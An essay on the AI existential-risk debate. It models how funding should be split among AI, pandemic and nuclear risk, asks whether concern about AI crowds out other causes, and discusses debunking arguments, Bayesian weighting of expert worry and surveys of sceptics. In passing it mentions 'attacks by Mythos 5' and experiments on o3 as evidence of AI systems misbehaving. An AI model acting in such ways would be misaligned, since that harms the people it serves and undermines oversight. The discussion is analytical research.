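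Nuclear risk gets much less philanthropic money than AI. People in the effective altruism movement usually put the total at about $30 million a year, an estimate that one member based on conversations with senior people in the field in early 2024. At that time Coefficient Giving alone was spending between five and six times as much on AI. If nuclear philanthropy has stayed at the same level, the ratio for 2026 will be more than 33 to one, and biosecurity, which received about the same as nuclear risk in 2024, will get at least five times as much. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest nuclear donors, announced in 2021 that it was leaving the field.

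Governments have the opposite priorities. In 2024 the US Congress gave about $2.6 billion to the National Nuclear Security Administration's non-proliferation programmes, and a little over $1 billion to the agency that pays for vaccines and drugs against pandemics and biological attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that began in 2023 with £100 million, a large sum for AI safety but a very small one compared with a nuclear budget.

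Company spending is the hardest part to estimate, so staff numbers serve as a proxy. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated in March that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. She called the investment in safety roles a rounding error compared with the money spent making the systems more powerful. AI safety may look well funded next to biosecurity grants, but it will look very poorly funded next to AI development.

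### When an unequal division is the right one

How much money each problem should get depends on how important it is and on how quickly extra money stops helping, so equal shares would be a strange goal. Few people think that asteroids should get as much money as pandemics, because an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction is so unlikely.

People often assume that returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of the money spent on a problem does the same amount of good. Going from $1 million to $2 million then helps as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. If *w* is a problem's importance and *x* is the money spent on it, the total benefit is *w* × log *x*, and the benefit of one more dollar is *w*/*x*.

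If another dollar would do more good on pandemics than on AI, moving a dollar from AI to pandemics would help. The best division is the one where no such move helps, so the ratio of importance to spending, *w*/*x*, must be the same for every problem. Spending is then proportional to importance. If three problems have importance *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, the first should get *w*₁/(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃) of the budget, and the same rule holds for any number of problems.

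Importance here combines how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how much of the danger people can remove by working on it. For simplicity, suppose the last two are the same for AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Suppose too that everyone agrees on the chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic (3%) and from nuclear war (2%), both invented figures. The best division of research effort then depends on how likely someone thinks an existential catastrophe from AI is.

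| Chance of a catastrophe from AI | Share for AI | Share for pandemics | Share for nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 5% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 59% | 39% |

The 25% figure is the median among the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026, and 5% is a typical median among AI researchers in general. The last row represents a sceptic's view. People with these three views can all apply the same rule correctly and still disagree completely about where the money should go.

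Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants for AI and biosecurity, taken together with the $30 million for nuclear risk, split 79% to AI, 15% to biosecurity and 7% to nuclear risk. The safety leader would find that about right. Someone who accepted the AI researchers' 5% would say AI gets far too much, and the sceptic would call the split absurd. The claim that AI gets too much is therefore mostly a claim about probabilities, and a critic who gives none leaves out what people disagree about.

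That comparison counts only philanthropy. The rule applies to all the money spent on each problem, because a dollar from Congress can do as much good as a dollar from a foundation. Adding the two American budgets to the total cuts AI's share to about 9%. With the same invented odds for pandemics and nuclear war, AI gets too little if its chance of causing a catastrophe is higher than about 0.5%. A donor who believed the 5% figure should give everything to AI until the balance improved.

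Most of the public money is not aimed at existential risk, though. A programme that keeps uranium away from terrorists might prevent an attack on one city, but it does much less to prevent a war that ends civilisation. If a tenth of the two budgets addresses existential risk, the threshold for AI rises from 0.5% to about 4%. Counting what governments and companies spend on AI safety would raise the threshold further. Someone who estimates the risk from AI at 5% would then be nearly satisfied with the present division.

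The critic may also want to prevent global catastrophes of any kind, not only existential ones. Nuclear war is much more likely to kill a billion people than to kill everyone, so such a critic could reasonably raise its weight from 2 to 10. With AI at 5 and pandemics at 3, nuclear war's best share then rises from 20% to 56%, and AI's falls from 50% to 28%. Many arguments about whether AI gets too much effort are really about which catastrophes to count.

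The best division also depends on how quickly returns shrink. If they shrink more slowly, so that the benefit grows with the square root of spending, the best shares are proportional to the square of each problem's importance. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, AI's share rises from 50% to 66%. But a field may be unable to use more money for a while because it lacks people or good projects. AI safety has been short of people, so even a donor who is very worried about AI has a reason to spend some of the money meant for AI safety later or elsewhere.

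### Whether attention to AI takes it from other problems

Crowding out happens when one problem loses attention or resources because another gained them. In Hilgartner and Bosk's model it is unavoidable, since a full arena can take up a new problem only by dropping an old one. Four AI researchers argued in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023 that making extinction by AI a global priority was likely to distract people from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, because institutions have finite attention and people copy one another in choosing what to attend to. Other critics were more concerned about the harm AI does now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

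The *Noema* argument is sound only if the total is fixed. Nisbet and Huge say that one issue displaces another unless the arena's capacity grows. That capacity can grow. Journals on existential risk did not have 150 places in 2010 for AI papers to fill, and a donor who becomes frightened of AI may give away money they would otherwise have kept.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge that talk of existential risk from AI draws attention away from its present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits,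 and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the second increase was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. In the third study, every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, including those who had just read the existential-risk headlines.

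In the second study, however, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The third study, which had more participants, found a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily have been due to chance. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large or consistent distraction effect, but a small effect on some kinds of judgement is still possible.

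Hoes said in a University of Zurich news release that talking about distant dangers need not make people less alert to present ones. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went further and treated the finding as proof that the claim of distraction is false. That is too strong, because a participant can rate bias, misinformation and extinction all ten out of ten, while a foundation with $10 million has to choose among them. The participants were also members of the public who had read a few headlines, not grant officers or ministers who had heard about AI risk for years. They compared harms from AI only with each other, so their answers are little evidence of whether AI takes money from work on nuclear war.

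*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

In late 2023, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum looked for signs that concern about existential risk was displacing institutions' attention to AI's present harms. The author works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about existential risk than to their critics. Policy was the clearest place to look. President Biden's order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers, and several critics of the focus on extinction welcomed it. President Trump revoked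 it in January 2025. The British government's AI summit, held a few days after the order, is better evidence of displacement, since three of its four discussions of risk were about subjects related to existential risk. The organisers had said in advance that other forums were better suited to present harms.

Grants for work on AI's present harms showed no sign of displacement either. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. It gave the group another $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after a spring of heavy news coverage of extinction risk. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. In Google search data, a rise in searches about existential risk was associated with fewer searches about AI and copyright but more about the Algorithmic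 Justice League. For most of the other topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

The author admitted that each piece of evidence was weak. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so some August grants may reflect decisions made before the spring. Searches for two subjects can rise together because AI is in the news. Nobody knows how much the critics would have received if the warnings about extinction had never appeared. But if those warnings had quickly drawn money and political attention away from present harms, the author should have seen some sign of it by then, and found very little.

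Researchers would have to follow budgets over several years to measure displacement properly. *The rise and fall of global health issues*, which applies the model of public arenas to Covid-19, notes that scholars judge whether a health problem is on the agenda by pledges of support, policy changes and money committed. For existential risks, researchers could compare how nuclear and biosecurity grants later changed at foundations that took up AI and at similar foundations that did not.

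Coefficient Giving, the biggest donor to AI safety, more than doubled its biosecurity grants in 2025 and did so again in 2026, while its AI grants grew at a similar rate. It evidently did not fund AI safety by cutting biosecurity, although biosecurity grants might have grown faster without AI. MacArthur decided to leave the nuclear field before most of the growth in AI grants, so AI is unlikely to have caused that decision.

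It is harder to add people than money, and AI safety seems to have drawn some of its people from other causes. The early 2024 conversations that produced the nuclear estimate suggested that the field's growth came partly from people and organisations moving over and otherwise from newcomers. Rethink Priorities, one of the organisations moving over, was starting a think tank on AI policy.

The clearest case in the research record is from 2020, when Jehn and colleagues found that the number of papers on existential and global catastrophic risk dropped, though scientific output in general did not. Papers on pandemics increased, while every other cluster, including AI, shrank or stayed the same size. Researchers probably put aside other work to study Covid-19. The same happened in biology and medicine, where papers about Covid-19 increased rapidly and papers on everything else decreased.

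## Whether the origins of a belief count against it

In 2020, some scientists probably put aside other work to study Covid-19 because journals were eager for papers on it, but their motives did not make the virus any less dangerous. Likewise, even if the appeal explanation is completely right, whether AI will cause human extinction depends on how the systems work and what people do with them. But motives may matter to someone deciding how far to trust the people who worry about AI.

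### From the genetic fallacy to a debunking argument

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had a skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Some people have suggested that the disease gave him his ideas about alienation. Even if it did, anyone rejecting those ideas still has to find something wrong with Marx's arguments for them.

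Origins do sometimes matter, though. Someone who tosses a coin to decide what to believe has no justification for the result, because the coin has no connection with the truth. Kahane calls a process like this "off track". A debunking argument tries to show that a belief came from such a process. Applied to AI risk, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People believe that AI could cause human extinction because the idea is absorbing and familiar from fiction.
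2. How absorbing or familiar an idea is has no connection with whether it is true.
3. Therefore, these people's belief is unjustified.

This avoids the genetic fallacy because the conclusion is about the believers and leaves open what AI will do.

Kahane argues that a belief's causes debunk it only if they explain it so fully that good reasons played no part. Every belief has some causes that are unrelated to its truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt the theory of relativity. Nor is it enough to show that an idea's charm drew someone's attention to it. People can also adopt a belief for a bad reason and later find good reasons to keep it.

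A critic who counts a belief's origins against it has to know why a particular person holds it. Karnofsky found AI risk fascinating in 2007 but stayed sceptical for years, so fascination alone can't explain why he eventually believed in it. The criticism applies much better to a student who accepted the idea at a conference because clever friends were excited about it, and never checked the argument.

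The claim that appeal has no connection with truth is also a little too strong. Clever people tend to lose interest in a puzzle once they spot a simple mistake in it, so an argument that absorbs them for years probably doesn't contain one. This is only weak evidence that the argument is right, since alchemy absorbed Isaac Newton for decades.

Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, describe a dilemma for sweeping attempts to debunk morality. Either the suspicious influence is not a main basis for the beliefs, or it doesn't make them unjustified. Critics of AI risk face a similar dilemma. Excitement would be a bad basis for believing in the danger, but it is probably the main basis for only some believers. Many more would say they believe because the argument seemed sound, which is a good kind of reason. Kumar and May think that debunking arguments based on empirical evidence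 can escape the dilemma. A critic of AI risk might pick one group, such as new members of student clubs, and test whether making the subject more exciting changes what they believe.

*Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that if people hold a moral belief partly because they recognise good reasons for it, an explanation that omits those reasons is incomplete, as it would be for a mathematical belief. A sociologist could explain why a mathematician believes a theorem by describing her teachers, her salary and her love of puzzles, without mentioning that she had checked the proof. The two sides of the AI risk debate disagree about whether the case for worrying is sound. The comparison with mathematics can't settle that, but it means a critic has to examine the case before explaining why people accept it.

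Even a successful debunking argument is, in Kahane's words, "purely negative". If nobody had a good reason to think AI dangerous, it wouldn't follow that AI is safe. Kahane also discusses a more modest view held by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that when evolution explains why everyone shares an attitude, their agreement is no longer evidence for it, since everyone would have had the attitude anyway. This leaves open whether the attitude is justified.

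Kahane considers this too weak for beliefs that rest on intuition alone, because nothing else supports them once the intuition is gone. Most of the case for AI risk consists of arguments and experiments that anyone can examine, so Parfit's version fits it better. The main exception is the final estimate of how likely disaster is. Someone who has read everything and puts the chance at 25%, when another reader puts it at 5%, is relying heavily on personal judgement, which the idea's appeal could easily influence.

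### How much other people's worry is worth

Philosophers often ask only whether a debunked belief is justified or not. Yeo, in *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, works with degrees of confidence instead, and concludes that debunking arguments affect some people and not others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to work out how much. Let *R* mean that a risk is real and *W* that thoughtful people worry about it. Then:

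*P*(*R* given *W*) = *P*(*W* given *R*) × *P*(*R*) ÷ [*P*(*W* given *R*) × *P*(*R*) + *P*(*W* given not *R*) × *P*(not *R*)]

Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability that the risk is real, and thinks there is a 90% chance that thoughtful people would worry about it if it were. How their worry should change that probability depends on how often they would worry about a risk that was not real. Out of 1,000 possible dangers with these odds, 100 would be real, and thoughtful people would worry about 90 of those.

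| How often they worry about unreal dangers | Unreal dangers they worry about | Chance that a danger is real if they worry | Chance that it is real if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 50% | 1% |
| 60% | 540 | 14% | 3% |
| 90% | 810 | 10% | 10% |

If thoughtful people seldom worry about unreal dangers, their worry raises the probability that this danger is real from 10% to 50%. If the ideas are so appealing that these people would worry about 60% of unreal dangers, the probability rises only to 14%. At 90%, their worry leaves it at 10%. The probability would fall below 10% only if people were more likely to worry about a danger when it is unreal than when it is real, and the appeal of the ideas alone is no reason to expect that.

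Someone who reached 50% by trusting the worried people should therefore lower their estimate to 14% after learning how appealing the idea is, but this correction doesn't apply to anyone who never took those people's opinion into account.

Suppose this person then examines the arguments and experiments directly, and finds results that are three times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't. That would raise a probability of 14% to 33%, or one of 50% to 75%. The factor of three is the same for both because it doesn't depend on why anyone else was worried. The results of the experiments on o3, for example, are the same whatever drew the researchers to the subject. But someone has to judge what they imply about human extinction, and that person may also find the idea alluring.

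The number of worried people can also be misleading, because many of the early worriers had read the same few books and talked to one another. If ten people came to worry independently about a highly alluring danger, each would multiply the odds by 1.5, and together they would raise the probability from 10% to about 86%. If all ten were instead trusting the same book, they would not be much better evidence than one person who trusted it.

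All these figures are invented, and nobody has measured how often thoughtful people worry about dangers that turn out to be unreal. In the 2015 reply to Matthews, Wiblin admitted one reason to suspect that the rate is high. People throughout history have believed they were living at a crucial time, with a disaster or a huge gain close at hand. They were sometimes right, as when physicists invented nuclear weapons, but usually wrong. But most of them had not studied a particular technology, so their record may be a poor guide to how often AI researchers raise false alarms.

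### Whose concern should count

Wiblin thought Matthews was wrong about who worried about AI, and that his complaint about computer scientists would fail even if he were right. He asked readers to imagine that the people most worried about AI were chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors. Their jobs would give them no selfish reason to worry, but hardly anyone would find their concern more persuasive than that of computer scientists. Many people had previously cited computer scientists' lack of concern as a reason not to worry. A critic who dismisses the experts as biased and everyone else as ignorant holds a view that is "unresponsive to anyone else's judgement". Wiblin added that the people closest to a technology are naturally the first to notice its dangers.

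The table supports part of this. If people's calm would lower the probability that a danger is real, their worry has to raise it, at least a little. When an idea is so alluring that people would worry about 60% of such dangers even if they were unreal, calm lowers the probability from 10% to 3% and worry raises it to 14%. So anyone who took comfort from the computer scientists' calm has to give their alarm some weight.

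But the critic may reasonably give more weight to clever people who are calm about AI risk than to those who are alarmed, because resistance to a very tempting idea is much more informative than acceptance of it. Wiblin's argument doesn't account for this difference.

A critic can also consistently discount both computer scientists' worry and chefs' lack of concern, since each might exist whether or not the danger was real. On some questions nobody's opinion is worth much, and it makes sense to look at the evidence directly. Wiblin's charge is fair against critics who won't do that, or who can't name any group whose concern would change their minds.

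The best evidence would come from people who understand AI and have no attachment to the idea that it is dangerous. The AI researchers who had thought little about the subject have no such attachment, but their 5% estimate was hardly a considered judgement. It is more informative when people study the case for years and then abandon a position they were attached to, and some of the people who have done this became less worried.

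### Who stays to write the arguments

Ben Garfinkel was a researcher at Bostrom's institute who had taken up the subject after reading *Superintelligence* and finding it convincing. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), he said his estimate of the chance of an existential accident had since fallen roughly tenfold.

One of his objections was that even if most possible goals would lead a powerful AI to harm people, this is a poor way to predict what engineers will build. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, but nobody expects to fly in a plane like that. He also expected AI to improve gradually, so people would see small failures before any large one. The attacks by Mythos 5 in 2026 fit that expectation. They are evidence that the problem is real and that researchers can find it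 before a system is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

Garfinkel was surprised that so few people had published detailed objections in the six years since the book appeared. Critics often made points that Bostrom had already answered, such as the claim that a truly intelligent machine would know better than to make paperclips. Better critiques by Hanson, Katja Grace and the essayist Brian Tomasik got little attention. Garfinkel suspected that readers who noticed a gap in the argument blamed their own lack of expertise, or assumed somebody had dealt with it in a private document. Because so many people accepted the argument, others supposed experts must have checked it. Lempel called this an information cascade, in which each person relies on the judgement of others who have done the same.

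The argument's vague concepts, such as "intelligence" and "goals", also make its mistakes hard to identify. Garfinkel compared the argument to Zeno's paradox, an ancient Greek argument that motion is impossible. Zeno's conclusion is plainly false, but until about 1900 nobody could explain clearly what was wrong with his reasoning, because they lacked the mathematics. Garfinkel therefore thought that critics' sense that the argument was flawed deserved some weight, even if they couldn't identify the flaw.

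Garfinkel thought the danger might be real despite the gaps in the argument for it, just as a theorem can be true even when a proof of it has gaps. He also pointed out that making and marketing the 2017 film *The Boss Baby* had cost more than had ever been spent on long-term AI safety and governance. He thought the field deserved at least five times as much as the film.

Good rebuttals may also be missing because the people who could write them have lost interest. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes a model of this by the economist Philip Trammell. People who find the first argument for an unusual claim weak stop listening. The rest raise an objection and hear the reply, and those who aren't persuaded leave too. After several rounds, most of the people who know the arguments well believe the claim, even if most people would reject it after hearing every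 argument.

Suppose the case for a claim has five steps, and at each step a fifth of the remaining readers object and stop reading. Out of 1,000 readers, about 330 reach the end, and all of them believe the claim. Whichever step a sceptic objected to, these believers can truthfully say that four out of five people who considered that step accepted it, even though two-thirds of all the readers rejected the case.

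In 2023 a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety published some of the group's discussion of how this affects AI risk. One colleague compared the subject to Christian theology, where many more people work full-time on defending the faith than on refuting it, so the written arguments look one-sided even to a fair-minded reader. But the colleague also remembered a similar imbalance in the arguments for evolution against creationism, so the side with more writers can be right. The member who published the discussion still put the chance of disaster at around 10%.

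Readers replied that a sound case would also attract many arguments in its favour and few good ones against it. One pointed out that people had been arguing both sides for years, so there were probably few major considerations left to find. A reader of Noosphere89's post had become more worried over four years, partly because the critics, including Hanson, seemed to miss the main points. But weak rebuttals are only modest evidence for a case, because we would expect them both when it is sound and when its best critics have left. Prizes for opposing arguments, like Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, can help keep some of those critics involved.

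Leaving out a rebuttal can make a large difference to readers. In a small, informal survey of the American public, AI Impacts found that adding counterarguments reversed the effect of arguments for AI risk. People may have been responding to the presence of a counterargument regardless of its quality, and the group suggested including a reply to each counterargument next time.

### Biases that favour scepticism

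People who worry about AI risk have debunking arguments of their own. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compares doubts about AI risk to other kinds of scientific scepticism, looks for their root causes, and proposes ways to reduce them among AI researchers. In a longer survey with the same main title, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort the sceptics' arguments by "type of mistaken thinking".

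Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say at the start that their survey will implicitly reveal the critics' motivations, but later say they can't in good faith comment on hidden motivations. Much of what follows deals with the arguments themselves. For example, they answer the remark that worrying about superintelligence is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars by quoting the reply that people are already spending heavily on building more capable AI. A better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. That reply properly answers the objection, whereas calling an objection a type of mistaken thinking doesn't refute it, just as calling AI risk a religion doesn't refute AI risk.

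People can have reasons for scepticism about AI risk that have nothing to do with whether the risk is real. Someone who earns a living by building AI has a financial reason to believe it is safe. Human extinction is unpleasant to think about, and an academic who predicts it may lose the respect of colleagues. Matthews blamed his own early scepticism partly on a distaste for anything that sounded like futurism.

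These influences make people's calm less reassuring. Suppose that unreal dangers seldom attract thoughtful people, as in the top row of the table, but that money, discomfort and embarrassment stop half of those who would otherwise worry. If people worry anyway, the probability that the danger is real still rises from 10% to 50%. If they stay calm, it falls only to 6%, compared with 1% without these influences. For an idea that is both embarrassing and highly alluring, neither reaction changes the probability much. Worry raises it to 14%, and calm lowers it to 8%.

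Wiblin thought it unhelpful to accuse opponents of bias without evidence of how large the biases are on each side, and nobody seems to have such evidence for AI risk. Some of the suspected motives apply to both sides. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) attributes the strong claims AI researchers have made since the field's early days to vague theory, the researchers' worldviews and the temptation to exploit the turmoil around AI. These causes are as much a reason to distrust a confident promise that AI will cure every disease as a confident prediction that it will kill everyone.

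### How often people explain away the other side

In public arguments about AI risk, each side can seem to mostly psychoanalyse the other. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested something close to this impression in *Why They Disagree* by mapping the reasons guests gave on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews popular with AI researchers and company heads. They covered almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and broke it into conclusions and the premises behind them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196 of them.

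The guests drew 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues grouped the chains of reasoning on each side by the causes and effects in them. Debunking was rare. In two of about 101 chains on the optimistic side, guests attributed the fear of AI to fiction and culture. In one, a guest attributed it to the status anxiety of prominent men in science, who are used to being the cleverest people around, and in another a guest called it religion-like. In ten chains, guests made a claim about AI itself, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future.

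The pessimists didn't do much debunking either. In six of their roughly 115 chains, they said complacency or denial was delaying safety work, partly because the danger is unsettling to think about. Their most common argument, made in 14 chains, was that a superintelligent AI would pursue goals that had no place for humans. Four other chains described a hostile uprising like that of Skynet or Frankenstein's monster, so the suspicion that fiction influences some people's reasoning has some basis.

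One podcast is a narrow sample. Guests who have agreed to talk about technology for two or three hours may be less inclined to question their opponents' motives than someone writing a short article, and Evans and Cegłowski questioned such motives at length. Koçak and colleagues also studied only the reasons people gave, which may differ from the causes of their beliefs. So although the study is good evidence that these speakers seldom relied on debunking, it is weak evidence about whether debunking would have been justified.

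The models also compared 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk to find the basic point on which each pair disagreed. Of these disagreements, 40% were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts and 19% were about present or past facts. Only 11% were about values. For example, Yampolskiy and LeCun, a leading AI researcher who is optimistic, both thought extinction unacceptable but disagreed about whether AI would improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up.

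Koçak and colleagues compare their results with an earlier project in which other researchers brought small groups of opposing experts together for months of discussion. Those experts also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and their views ended up little closer. If the sceptics were unconvinced only because they had left before hearing the best arguments, so much discussion should have persuaded more of them.
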